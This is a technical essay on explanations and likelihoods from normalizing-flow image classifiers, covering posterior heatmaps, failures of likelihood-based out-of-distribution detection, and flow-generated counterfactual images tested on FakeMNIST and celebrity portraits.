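Posterior heatmaps are meant to show which parts of a picture support a given class. Just before its final step, the flow has 3,072 feature maps, each a grid of 7 by 7 cells. ResNet-50 would keep only the average of each map. The flow can't discard any information, so it applies a discrete cosine transform, which converts the 49 values of each map into 49 new ones. One is proportional to the average, and the rest record how the map varies across the grid. Like a rotation, the transform is reversible and preserves distances.

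To make a heatmap for class y, one subtracts the class mean from the latent code and reverses the transform:

w(y) = DCT⁻¹(z − μ_y)

This gives 3,072 numbers for each cell c of the grid. Since the transform preserves distances, the squared distance to the class mean is a sum over the 49 cells:

‖z − μ_y‖² = Σ_c ‖w_c(y)‖²

When the classes are equally common, the log-posterior is minus half this squared distance, minus a term that all classes share:

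S = log Σ_k exp(−½‖z − μ_k‖²)

Mackowiak and colleagues divide S into 49 parts, S_c, and give each cell the value

Q_c(y) = −½‖w_c(y)‖² − S_c

Adding up the 49 values gives log p(y|x) exactly.

For a photograph labelled "bow tie", the maps for bow tie and sunglasses mark specific places, while the map for suit covers a large area. Another photograph shows a limpkin, a wading bird, and the model gives 33.1% to limpkin and 23.3% to vulture. The paper interprets the maps as showing that the head suggests a limpkin and the feathers a vulture or an eagle. In a third photograph, the maps for Rottweiler and Appenzeller, two dog breeds, highlight the same area, and the map for soccer ball highlights a different one.

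Mackowiak and colleagues argue that such a heatmap is just another way of writing the model's output, not a post-hoc explanation. That is true of the heatmap's total, but the total doesn't determine the values of individual cells, because S_c can take any values that add up to S. They acknowledge this freedom. When they spread S evenly, differences between classes were hard to see, because the variation across the grid that all classes share is much larger. They instead gave each cell a share based on its own density, plus a constant of 0.03, because this produced the best contrast.

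An example with a two-cell grid shows how much the choice matters. Suppose −½‖w_c‖² is −100 in the left cell and −40 in the right cell for class A, and −102 and −41 for class B. The totals are −140 and −143, so A has a posterior of about 0.95. S is about −139.95, and the table shows two ways of dividing it between the cells.

| Map | Left cell | Right cell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with S spread evenly | −30.02 | 29.98 | −0.05 |
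| B, with S spread evenly | −32.02 | 28.98 | −3.05 |
| A, with −101 of S on the left | 1.00 | −1.05 | −0.05 |
| B, with −101 of S on the left | −1.00 | −2.05 | −3.05 |
| A minus B, either way | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

For the same model, picture and posterior, an even spread makes the right cell look like strong evidence for both classes, while the other division makes the left cell brighter for both.

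The prediction is the sum of all 49 cells in a heatmap, but the caption to the published heatmaps also says that the bright areas sum to the prediction. The total is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't be above zero.

### A map of the likelihood

Only one of the visualizations by Mackowiak and colleagues concerns the marginal likelihood, which most distinguishes a flow from an ordinary classifier. This saliency map gives each cell the value −log Σ_y p(y) N(w_c(y); 0, I), which measures how improbable the cell's features are when their probability is averaged over the classes. Mackowiak and colleagues describe the map as a spatial decomposition of p(x) that shows which parts of the image contain the most information.

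Unlike the posterior heatmap, the saliency map doesn't add up to the quantity it is meant to break down. The marginal likelihood averages over classes once for the whole image, while the map averages separately in each cell. Suppose one cell has density 1 under class A and 0.01 under class B, and a second cell has the reverse. Together the two cells have density 0.01 under either class, so their true average is also 0.01. Averaging within each cell first gives 0.505 for each, and the product is 0.255, about 25 times too high. The map also leaves out the Jacobian term, which is part of the likelihood of x.

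### Comparing two classes, and the same split in an ordinary network

The last row of the table above suggests a better heatmap. Subtracting one class's map from another's removes S_c, however one chose to divide it. To see what remains, write v_c for the picture's features in cell c and m_c(y) for the corresponding part of the class mean, so that w_c(y) = v_c − m_c(y). Then

Q_c(A) − Q_c(B) = (m_c(A) − m_c(B)) · v_c − ½(‖m_c(A)‖² − ‖m_c(B)‖²)

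The difference at each cell is a weighted sum of the cell's features plus a constant, and the 49 differences add up to the log-odds between the two classes. For the limpkin and the vulture, the total would be log(33.1/23.3), or about 0.35, and a difference map would show whether the bird's head favours the limpkin over the vulture. For the two dog breeds, the total would be about 3.3. Their separate maps show that both classes' scores depend on the dog, but a difference map could show which parts of the dog favour the Rottweiler.

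An ordinary network can provide almost the same thing. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping for networks that average their feature maps and then apply a linear layer, as ResNet-50 does. Both steps are linear, so one can apply the weights in each cell first and add up the cells afterwards:

score of class y = Σ_c Σ_k a_k(y) f_k(c)

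Here f_k(c) is the value of feature map k in cell c, and a_k(y) is its weight for class y. The inner sum is the class activation map. It splits the class score exactly among the cells if the layer's constant term is set to zero, as Zhou and colleagues do. The difference between two classes' maps splits their log-odds exactly, as the flow's difference map does. It is also linear in the features.

The flow's weights can vary from cell to cell, while class activation mapping uses the same weights everywhere. If the flow's class means differed only in their averaged features, its weights would also be uniform, and its difference map would have the same form as the one from class activation mapping, apart from a constant. The averaged features do dominate in the trained flow. Patterns that distinguish left from right contribute very little because training included random horizontal flips.

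Class activation maps have an ambiguity like that of S_c. Kim, Choe and colleagues (*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, 2021) point out that adding the same constant to every class's scores changes the maps but not the probabilities. They also object that people usually set a map's negative values to zero and rescale the rest before displaying it, so the map no longer sums to anything the network computed.

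Extending the method to other architectures can cause worse errors. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that couldn't use the bottom 24% of the image, and found that Grad-CAM and most related methods still highlighted objects there. These methods give each feature map a single weight, even when later layers treat its cells differently. The flow's difference map avoids this error because any cell where the two class means agree is zero. The original method also avoids it because averaging treats all cells alike.

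Kim and colleagues then built an ordinary network with no leftover term to distribute. For each cell, their model, CALM, outputs the probability that the decisive cue is in that cell and the picture belongs to class y. These probabilities sum to p(y|x). They tested CALM's difference maps on 191 pairs of bird classes that differ in one to three body parts, such as the head or the wing, using annotations that show where those parts are. On a score of how well the maps picked out the right pixels, CALM averaged 34.3, class activation mapping 29.6, and four gradient-based methods between 13.9 and 21.4. But with CALM, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.5% to 70.4%.

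Mackowiak and colleagues could have run the same test on their flow, but instead they show examples of the heatmaps. They measure only accuracy, calibration, and behaviour on corrupted or attacked images. Zhou and colleagues had already tested their 2015 method quantitatively. They used its maps to draw boxes around objects, without any boxes in training, and had a top-5 error of 37.1% on the ImageNet localisation test, compared with 34.2% for an older network trained with boxes.

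A heatmap can locate an object without showing the evidence for a decision, and class activation maps have known faults even at locating objects, the easier task. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, notes that averaging can exaggerate features that are active only in small areas and that negative weights can hide parts of the object. The flow's difference maps rely mainly on averaged features and have negative weights, so they may well have the same problems.

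### Whether a cell stands for a place in the picture

All these heatmaps rely on the assumption that each cell of the grid represents the part of the picture at the same position. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that nothing guarantees this for class activation maps, because each cell can draw on a large part of the image and training only constrains the sum over cells. The same applies to the flow, whose pictures are 224 pixels wide but whose cells can each in principle depend on an area 538 pixels wide, compared with 426 for ResNet-50. Invertibility doesn't solve the problem, because it only guarantees that the 49 cells together determine the picture, not that each cell describes the patch at its own position.

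Mackowiak and colleagues measured how far the influence reaches in practice. They computed how strongly the features of a cell near the centre respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and averaged the result over test images. For β up to 4, the response stays above half its peak over an area only 64 pixels wide, which they describe as almost the narrowest possible. At higher β the area is wider and closer to ResNet-50's. They suggest that local detail may matter more than long-range structure for estimating likelihoods.

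This is the best evidence in the paper that training for density helps with explanation. A heatmap from a low-β flow more credibly shows where the evidence is than one from a flow trained only to classify, although the low-β model is also less accurate. The measurement covers only tiny changes and averages over images, so hiding a distant part of the picture might still alter a cell considerably.

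Brendel and Bethge obtained a firm guarantee without a flow. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), they modified ResNet-50 so that each cell depends only on a small patch of the image, and averaged the class scores over all patches. With 33-by-33-pixel patches, the correct class was among the model's top five for 87.6% of images. The model processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

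Because information from outside a patch cannot affect its score, Brendel and Bethge could trace mistakes to particular patches. For example, their model labelled a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of some green cucumber. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, since many training photographs show someone holding up a catch. Covering the patches that their heatmaps ranked highest lowered the confidence of four standard networks, including ResNet-50, more than covering the patches chosen by several attribution methods that had full access to those networks.

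## What flow likelihoods respond to in natural images

Mackowiak and colleagues found that their low-β flows respond mostly to local detail, which helps a heatmap because each cell then describes its own part of the picture. This focus on local detail may hurt the other use they suggest for likelihoods, separating a photograph that fits both cat and dog from one that fits neither. That use requires p(x|cat) to be high for pictures that look like cats and low for pictures that don't. Several groups have tested this, mostly on small photographs, by giving flows pictures unlike their training data.

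### The label's share of the likelihood

Training for likelihood barely rewards a flow for learning the classes, as the ImageNet flow's loss showed. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, illustrate this by treating a likelihood as the length of a compressed file. Knowing which of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a picture belongs to shortens the file by at most 3.3 bits on average, out of a total of about 10,800 bits at 3.5 bits per dimension.

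The label's share stays small even when the model is very confident. With C equally common classes, the correct one gets a probability of at least 1 − δ as long as its log-likelihood exceeds every other by

log C + log((1 − δ)/δ)

With ten classes and δ = 0.00001, this comes to 2.3 + 11.5 = 13.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 20 bits. The paper's figure of "about 6" is the same gap in base-10 logarithms. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so 20 bits is less than 0.01 bits per dimension. Real pictures differ from one another by far more than that.

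Even when a flow classifies a photograph as a dog with near certainty, the photograph's likelihood as a cat can be in the normal range for real pictures. Fetaya and colleagues plot the likelihoods of test pictures under the correct class and under the most probable wrong class. The two histograms overlap so much that the likelihood alone doesn't reveal whether a label is wrong. The difference between p(x|cat) and p(x|dog) helps identify the class, but p(x|cat) alone is a poor guide to whether x looks like a cat.

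Their model is a version of Glow, a flow made of coupling layers, with one Gaussian per class. They trained it in three ways.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 | 96.9% | 0.95 |
| Extra weight on the class | 83.2% | 3.54 | 99.0% | 1.10 |
| Split prior | 84.0% | 3.53 | 99.3% | 1.00 |

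The split prior reserves a few latent coordinates for the class and trains them much like the outputs of an ordinary classifier, leaving the others to describe the rest of the picture. On CIFAR-10 it adds 27 percentage points of accuracy and makes the density score less than 2% worse. (The density scores are comparable with each other but not quite with those in other papers, because the model also had to fit some added channels of noise.)

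The problem also occurs in PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. When the same group trained it on likelihood alone, it reached 25.5% accuracy. Giving the class extra weight in training raised accuracy to 85.8% but worsened the density score from 3.05 to 3.34 bits per dimension.

### Blended photographs

A more direct test uses obviously artificial pictures. Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes, as in a double exposure, in proportions ranging from all of one to all of the other. They set a threshold below which the model would reject an input as "not an image".

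On MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two digits, as one would hope, and every blend stayed above the threshold in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend stayed above the threshold in all 1,179 pairs, and the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs. The threshold wasn't lenient, since it rejected 21.4% of real test pictures.

Along the way, the class probabilities shifted smoothly from one class to the other. An intermediate blend of a cat and a dog can therefore get a fifty-fifty posterior and a high likelihood. Under the proposed reading, this means that the picture fits both classes well, but it is an overlay unlike any photograph in either class.

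To find out why the two datasets differ, the researchers pasted MNIST digits onto greyscale CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The digits were as easy to classify as before, and the flow reached 98% accuracy, but blends of these images got high likelihoods, as blends of photographs had. Blurring the backgrounds improved the density score from 4.58 bits per dimension to 3.30 and then to 1.67 (lower is better), while accuracy rose only from 98% to 99%.

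Their explanation is that the label accounts for much of the variation between plain MNIST images. Once we know that a digit is a 7, we can predict most of its pixels from the average 7. But when we know that a photograph shows a cat, we still don't know where the cat is, how it is sitting or what is behind it. A demonstration on plain digits is therefore weak evidence about how likelihoods behave on photographs.

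### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

If the class contributes so little to the likelihood, something else must mostly determine it. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) looked for the cause in the coupling layers. They wanted to explain an earlier finding that flows often assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on.

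The usual measure is a detection score, the probability that a random familiar picture gets a higher likelihood than a random unfamiliar one. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 6.0% against SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, so it gave the house numbers the higher likelihood about 94% of the time. When the datasets were swapped, the score was 98.4%, so the house numbers again usually got the higher likelihood.

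The coupling layer explains a good deal of this. In the form that Kirichenko and colleagues use, the layer adds the shift t before it multiplies by exp(s). Call the sum of pixel and shift e. It is small when −t is a good prediction of the pixel. If we treat this layer as the last one, the pixel contributes

s − ½ e² exp(2s)

to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The first term is the Jacobian's reward for stretching, and the second is the Gaussian's penalty for landing far from zero. The best s is −log |e|, which gives −log |e| − ½. Halving the prediction error therefore gains log 2, or one bit, for each value. A layer that transforms half of a CIFAR-10 picture could gain 1,536 bits this way, compared with the 20 bits that make a classification almost certain.

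The easiest way to predict a pixel is from its neighbours. Standard coupling layers copy some pixels and transform the others in a checkerboard pattern, so the neighbours are always available. Predicting from neighbours works on nearly any picture. A flow trained on photographs of clothing also predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well. Large areas of one colour, common in pictures of house numbers, are the easiest to predict.

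Kirichenko and colleagues found a second mechanism when they made each layer predict one half of the picture from the other. In the flow trained on clothing, the first layer encoded information about the top half of a digit in the bottom half. The second layer could then reproduce the top half from the bottom half, which should otherwise be impossible for a network that has never seen digits.

Two changes to the architecture each led the flow trained on clothing to give clothes higher likelihoods than digits on average. One made information pass through several layers before it could help predict the region it came from. The other narrowed the networks that compute s and t so that they could no longer copy their input. A flow trained on celebrity faces also improved, but it still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

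Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, found that training data had little effect on how flows ranked images by likelihood. They trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images sorted into more classes), house numbers, and 80 Million Tiny Images, a very large general collection. Any two models ranked images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96. A crude score based only on how much each pixel differs from the average of its surroundings correlated above 0.83 with a full flow's likelihoods.

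They also separated content from texture by splitting pictures into waves. The strengths of the waves mostly determine contrast and smoothness, while their positions determine the recognisable shapes. A hybrid with the strengths from one picture and the positions from another looks much more like the picture that supplied the positions. However, the likelihoods of the hybrids followed texture, with a correlation above 0.8 with those of the pictures that supplied the strengths and below 0.05 with those of the pictures that supplied the positions.

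### Why a perfect density would still favour plain pictures

One might hope that better training would cure this, but part of the effect remains even with a perfect model. Let P be the distribution of familiar pictures, Q the distribution of unfamiliar ones and P_θ the model. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity for the difference between the average log-likelihoods of the two groups:

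E_P[log P_θ] − E_Q[log P_θ] = KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(P‖P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL measures how badly the model fits each distribution, and the entropy H measures how varied a distribution is. When Q is much less varied than P, the entropy difference can outweigh the KL terms, so that the model assigns higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar pictures from Q.

For example, suppose familiar pictures follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the model matches it exactly. Halving every value, which is like halving the contrast, gives faded pictures. Per dimension, their KL term is 0.318 nats and the entropy difference is −0.693 nats, for a total of −0.375. The faded pictures therefore score 1,152 nats higher on average than the familiar ones, even though the model fits the familiar ones exactly.

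Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to images of house numbers. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to the clean images than to CIFAR-10 images. After they added noise with a standard deviation of just over 0.01, almost all of the house-number images had lower likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images.

The faded pictures in the example are easy to catch by checking for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Real pictures in the example score about 1,536 nats below the peak of the density, give or take 39, while the faded ones score only about 384 nats below it. A typicality test accepts an input only if its likelihood is in the usual range for training data. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the test can't detect unfamiliar pictures whose likelihoods fall in that range.

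### "Both classes or neither" on ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues use such a two-sided test with their ImageNet flow. They set the two limits so that equal shares of the training pictures fall above the upper one and below the lower one, because the likelihoods are spread very unevenly around their average. They then applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths, and measured how well the test separated corrupted pictures from clean ones. Here are the detection scores for some of the corruptions, in percent.

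| β | Average of 15 | Random noise | Low contrast | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (density only) | 77.5 | 94.9 | 96.7 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| 1 | 75.6 | 95.3 | 97.0 | 33.0 | 43.5 |
| 2 | 73.6 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 30.9 | 44.1 |
| 8 | 65.9 | 89.3 | 71.2 | 37.6 | 45.1 |
| ∞ (classes only) | 44.2 | 39.5 | 48.5 | 40.9 | 44.3 |

The paper reports an average of 67.9 for β = 1, but the 15 scores beside it average 75.6. The averages for the other values of β match their scores. With the corrected figure, detection gets steadily worse as β rises, and at β = ∞ the test does worse than guessing. The likelihoods of the most accurate models are therefore the least useful for detection.

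At low β, the test detects noise and reduced contrast very well, but it fails on snow, frost and brightness changes. A score of 33 for snow means snowy pictures usually have more typical likelihoods than clean ones. Snow adds fine detail, which lowers the likelihood, but it also reduces contrast, which raises it, so the two effects may partly cancel.

None of these corruptions changes what the photograph shows. A squirrel in artificial snow is still a squirrel, so high scores in this test would show that the flow can detect poor image quality, not that it can detect a picture that fits none of its classes, as the "neither" reading requires. The flow's classifications are also no more robust to corruption than ResNet-50's. On a standard measure of error, the flow scores 98.5 at β = 1 and 83.4 at β = ∞, compared with 78.2 for ResNet-50, although its predictions become somewhat more uncertain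 than ResNet-50's.

Making the flow misclassify a picture took deliberate alterations about twice as large as for ResNet-50, which is a real advantage. But the flows with β = 1 and β = 2 then had 100% confidence in the wrong class, even when the alteration wasn't designed to produce confidence. At most other values of β, the confidence was similar to ResNet-50's. When the alterations were also designed to pass the likelihood test, Mackowiak and colleagues noticed that the pictures lost contrast. They think the lower contrast raised the likelihood enough to offset the noise, so the total likelihood looked typical.

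A closer fit to the data wouldn't guarantee protection. Fetaya and colleagues prove this with an example in which nearly all of one class lies in a thin shell around a ball, with a few points inside the ball. The model spreads its probability for this class evenly over the ball and shell. In 3,072 dimensions, with a ball of radius 1 and a shell 0.01 thick, their combined volume is about 19 trillion times the ball's, so the model puts almost none of that probability inside the ball.

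Suppose the ball really contains one in a thousand points of this class and one in a million points of a second class. The two classes are equally common, and the model fits the second perfectly. A point in the ball then belongs to the first class with probability 0.999, but the model assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the second. The overall mismatch between the model and the data is only about 0.01 nats. Any point in the shell is within 0.01 of the ball, and moving it there raises its likelihood, so a test for low likelihoods would miss the change.

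### Ratios, later layers and embeddings

Comparing two likelihoods works better than using one. Schirrmeister and colleagues divide the likelihood from a flow trained on CIFAR-10 by that from a second flow trained on a general collection of tiny images. Smoothness and contrast affect both likelihoods similarly, so their effects largely cancel in the ratio. This is a practical version of the ratio that Le Lan and Dinh suggest.

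Their other method needs only one flow. Glow sets aside part of its latent code at each of three scales, and the last part goes through the most processing. When they swapped these parts between two images and ran the flow backwards, the last part determined which object appeared. It contributes little to the total likelihood, so they tried using its contribution alone as the detection score. These are the detection scores, in percent, for the flow trained on CIFAR-10.

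| Unfamiliar pictures | Full likelihood | Last scale only | Ratio to general flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8.8 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 69.3 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 51.7 | 60.0 | 66.8 |

The improvement on house numbers is large. CIFAR-100 is more relevant to someone using the "neither" reading, because its pictures resemble those of CIFAR-10 and differ mainly in which objects they show. Even the ratio is right only two times in three on CIFAR-100. The result also depends on the second model. Replacing the general flow with a PixelCNN++ trained on the same collection lowered the score for house numbers from 93.9 to 16.6.

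Training the flow to give low likelihoods to the general collection raised the CIFAR-100 score to about 85, and also using the class labels raised it to 88.5. Even with all of these additions, the flow did slightly worse on this harder task than an ordinary classifier without a likelihood, which had also trained on outside examples and scored 93.3 based on how uncertain its predictions were.

Kirichenko and colleagues got much better scores by fitting the flow to image embeddings instead of pictures. The embeddings came from EfficientNet, an ordinary network trained to classify ImageNet. With training on CIFAR-10, the score against house numbers rose from 6.0 to 73.3, and with training on celebrity faces it rose from 6.3 to 99.99. The embeddings have 1,792 numbers and the pictures have 3,072, a difference probably too small to explain the improvement. The density became a better guide to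 content once another network had extracted the content. But EfficientNet can't run backwards, so a flow fitted to its embeddings can't turn a latent code into an exact picture.

Kim and Yoon's method compares a picture's embedding with stored embeddings of the training pictures, adds more noise to the picture the less it resembles them, and then takes the flow's likelihood. This corrected the ranking on ten pairs of datasets. It worked about as well when the flow received only the noise. In that version, the embedding comparison detects unfamiliar pictures, and the flow does little more than measure the amount of noise.

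Exact densities work better for anomaly detection on tabular data than on images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets, and its plain likelihood had the highest average detection score of 14 methods, at 86%. They attribute the difference to tables usually having far fewer dimensions than images and weaker correlations between them. The trouble with photographs therefore seems to come from applying the density to pixels, because neighbouring pixels have nearly identical values.

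### Flows built on transformers

Almost all of this evidence, including the 2026 noise experiment, comes from coupling flows such as Glow. Flows built on transformers, such as TARFlow, STARFlow and Jet, generate much better images, but there appears to be no published test of how their likelihoods rank unfamiliar images. In *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) extend TARFlow and generate competitive images at up to 256 by 256 pixels. Their model still trains on likelihood alone, and knowing the label improves that likelihood no more than it does in an older flow.

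TARFlow may show the same pattern because it predicts each patch from the preceding ones, much as PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel. In tests by Schirrmeister and colleagues, PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 scored only 12.6% against house numbers. But TARFlow's ranking could differ because it trains on pictures with added noise, which may reduce the weight of fine detail, or because its higher-resolution versions model an autoencoder's codes instead of pixels.

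The classification results in *Flowing Backwards* come closest to testing this. Plain TARFlow's 40% accuracy on ImageNet might have been low because of the one-gradient shortcut, so the paper also evaluates linear classifiers trained on the flow's internal layers. The best of these did about as well as the shortcut, which suggests that the features contain limited class information. The paper attributes this to training on the likelihood alone.

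## Counterfactual images tested where the right answer is known

A normalizing flow can be inverted exactly even if its likelihoods don't identify unusual photographs. Researchers can use the inverse to make counterfactual images, which are edited pictures that the model puts in another class. To check these images against a known answer, they can build a dataset in which only a few pixels carry information about the label. If the classifier is accurate, a faithful counterfactual should change those pixels and leave the rest alone.

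### From a shifted code to a picture

Hvilshøj and colleagues compute the edited picture x̂ in one line. If the model puts picture x in class p and the target is class q, then

x̂ = f⁻¹(f(x) + α(μ̄_q − μ̄_p))

Here μ̄_p is the average latent code of the training pictures that the model assigns to class p, and α sets the size of the step. They expect background and pose to cancel out in these averages, so the difference between two averages contains only what distinguishes the classes. An edit takes one forward pass and one backward pass, while the implementation of one competing method allows up to a thousand queries by default. *CeFlow* (2023) applies the same shift to tabular data.

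The decision follows the nearest-mean rule, so there is a formula for the step that lands exactly on the boundary. Write w = μ_q − μ_p for the difference between the model's own class means. Then

α₀ = −w · (z − ½(μ_p + μ_q)) / (w · (μ̄_q − μ̄_p))

A picture on the boundary can be hard to read. In a picture halfway between a cat and a dog, for example, the ears don't clearly belong to either animal. The method therefore makes a second picture that is classified with higher confidence, using α₁ = 4/5 + α₀/2, a rule that Hvilshøj and colleagues chose by trial.

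In the earlier two-dimensional example, the class means were (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and the picture's code was (0.5, 3). If the average codes equal the means, α₀ is 0.125, which moves the code to (0, 3), where the classes tie. The second step, about 0.86, moves the original code to (−2.95, 3), where the target class has a probability above 0.9999. Neither step changes the second coordinate.

The second picture crosses the boundary only if α₁ is larger than α₀, which requires α₀ to be below 1.6. A picture at its own class mean has an α₀ of 0.5, so this condition fails only for codes unusually far from the target. With more than two classes, the new code can also end up nearest to the mean of a third class. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that the class isn't guaranteed to change, though they observed that it did in practice.

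The likelihood matters here only during training, when the flow learns from it how to turn latent codes into realistic pictures. The classifiers are IB-INNs, whose β setting involves a trade-off between accuracy and counterfactual quality. Values near 1 worked well for both.

### Ten pixels that carry the label

The controlled test uses FakeMNIST, a dataset in which Hvilshøj and colleagues gave every MNIST digit a new random label from 0 to 9 and marked that label by turning one of ten pixels in the top left corner white. A picture of a 3 might have the label 5, with the sixth pixel white. The digit is unrelated to the label, and the flow made no errors on the test set, so it must have used the corner pixels to classify the images.

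In the published example, the edits move the dot to the position for the target class and leave the digit unchanged. At the boundary between the two classes, the dot almost disappears, as it should if both are equally probable.

The same researchers, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, later measured this over the whole test set in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021). They trained one classifier to recognise the corner dots and another to recognise the digits, then measured how much each one's predictions changed after an edit. The flow's edits strongly affected the dot classifier's predictions but had no measurable effect on the digit classifier's. All the edits changed the flow's decision, and a separately trained classifier agreed with the new label for 99.98% of them.

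This is the clearest case of a flow explanation matching a known answer. But the task is easy because the signal is a single bright pixel unrelated to the rest of the picture. In photographs, the features that identify a class usually occur together with others that the model may not need.

### Lipstick or makeup

Hvilshøj and colleagues also trained flows on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, to recognise smiles, high cheekbones, lipstick and heavy makeup. The flows' error rates were close to those of Inception-V3, an ordinary classifier: 4.87% against 5.70% for lipstick and 12.68% against 10.84% for heavy makeup. The edits left hair, skin colour and background mostly unchanged, but some faces looked unrealistic, especially when a mouth had to open or close. The researchers attribute the unrealistic faces to their small networks and low-resolution pictures.

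They make a heatmap by subtracting the original picture from the edited one. The map for the lipstick model covers the whole face and, apart from its sign, is almost identical to the map for the makeup model. They conclude that the lipstick model has learned to detect makeup in general. That may be right, but the map would look the same if the model used only the lips.

A small example shows how. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, the redness of the lips and the redness of the cheeks. People with lipstick average 1 unit redder on the lips and 0.8 redder on the cheeks. Within each class, both numbers have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If a linear flow fits this data perfectly, the classifier's weights are

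Σ⁻¹(m_q − m_p) = (1, 0)

where m_p and m_q are the average pictures of the two classes and Σ is the covariance within each class. The cheeks get no weight because they add nothing once the redness of the lips is known. Yet the counterfactual moves the picture along m_q − m_p, which is (1, 0.8), so it reddens the cheeks as well. The edit shows how the classes differ in the data, including differences that the classifier ignores.

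Esser, Rombach and Ommer found something similar in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020), when they edited portraits using a difference of average codes. Adding a beard also changed the apparent gender in three of the four faces, which they attribute to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the data. The edits came from an autoencoder with a flow on top, with no classifier involved.

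FakeMNIST can't reveal this problem because the random labels remove any correlation between dot and digit. One could test the lipstick model by pasting only the edited lips into the original portrait and classifying the result, then doing the same with the cheeks. Hvilshøj and colleagues compare the maps by eye.

### Standard attribution methods on a flow

The same study ran four standard attribution methods on the face classifiers, including Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each pixel as the picture changes from a blank reference to the real one. The maps for the flows were scattered over the whole picture and only slightly denser on the face. The maps for Inception-V3 were cleaner and partly matched the regions that the counterfactual maps highlight.

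Hvilshøj and colleagues suspect the cause is ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. Ordinary networks apply it at almost every layer, which may filter noise out of the gradients. A flow would lose information if it applied ReLU to its main signal, so it uses ReLU only inside the small networks that compute s and t. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, as they acknowledge, because the Inception-V3 pictures also had a higher resolution.

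The lipstick example suggests another possible reason. Gradient methods measure something close to the weights, (1, 0), while the counterfactual map shows the class difference, (1, 0.8). Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and the best weights for correlated inputs can alternate in sign from one pixel to the next. A noisy map might therefore describe the flow's sensitivities more accurately than a smooth one. In either case, a flow may be harder to explain with standard tools than an ordinary network.

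### Scores that reward the wrong pictures

Looking at examples is a weak test of counterfactual images, but the usual scores have problems too. Searching for the smallest edit that changes a classifier's decision often produces an adversarial example, a change too faint for people to see. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) describes searching for counterfactuals and searching for adversarial examples as formally equivalent, so a score that rewards small edits can favour images that explain nothing.

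In their study of metrics, Hvilshøj and colleagues compared the flow's edits with those from two methods for ordinary classifiers. One changes the pixels directly by following gradients, and the other uses an autoencoder to guide the search towards typical members of the target class. The table gives averages over the test sets. The last column is the share of successful edits for which a separately trained classifier also predicts the new label.

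| Data and method | Decision changed | Distance from original | FID | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeMNIST, pixel search | 68.1% | 11.6 | 252.5 | 88.3% |
| FakeMNIST, guided search | 84.1% | 47.4 | 310.0 | 55.5% |
| FakeMNIST, flow | 100% | 6.8 | 0.1 | 99.98% |
| Faces, pixel search | 96.1% | 147 | 205.6 | 82.8% |
| Faces, guided search | 81.1% | 344 | 484.1 | 32.8% |
| Faces, flow | 99.3% | 684 | 98.4 | 89.9% |

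On FakeMNIST, the flow does better on every score. On faces, the pixel search does better on distance, although its edits look much less realistic. FID ranks the two methods correctly on faces but not on ordinary MNIST digits, where the pixel search scores 50.2 and the flow 90.7 (lower is better).

Another score, meant to measure interpretability, was better for an almost black picture than for a recognisable 8. It also depends on how the pixels are scaled. Changing their range from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1] raised the flow's score from 0.17 to 1.47, where lower is better. The flow does better than the guided search when both use the same scale, but its 1.47 on the second scale is worse than the guided search's 0.53 on the first.

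The researchers recommend combining a measure of realism such as FID with separately trained classifiers, because adversarial changes tend to work only on the model they were made for. They also warn against using the table to rank the methods. The flow's edits explain the flow's own classifications, while the other two methods explain those of an ordinary convolutional network, so any difference in the results could come from the classifiers.

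Scoring a counterfactual by whether a second classifier agrees with the new label can also penalise faithful explanations. Suppose a model relies on something it should ignore, such as the size of an object. A faithful counterfactual would change the size, but a sounder classifier would not assign the new label, so the counterfactual would score badly even though it correctly shows the model's fault.

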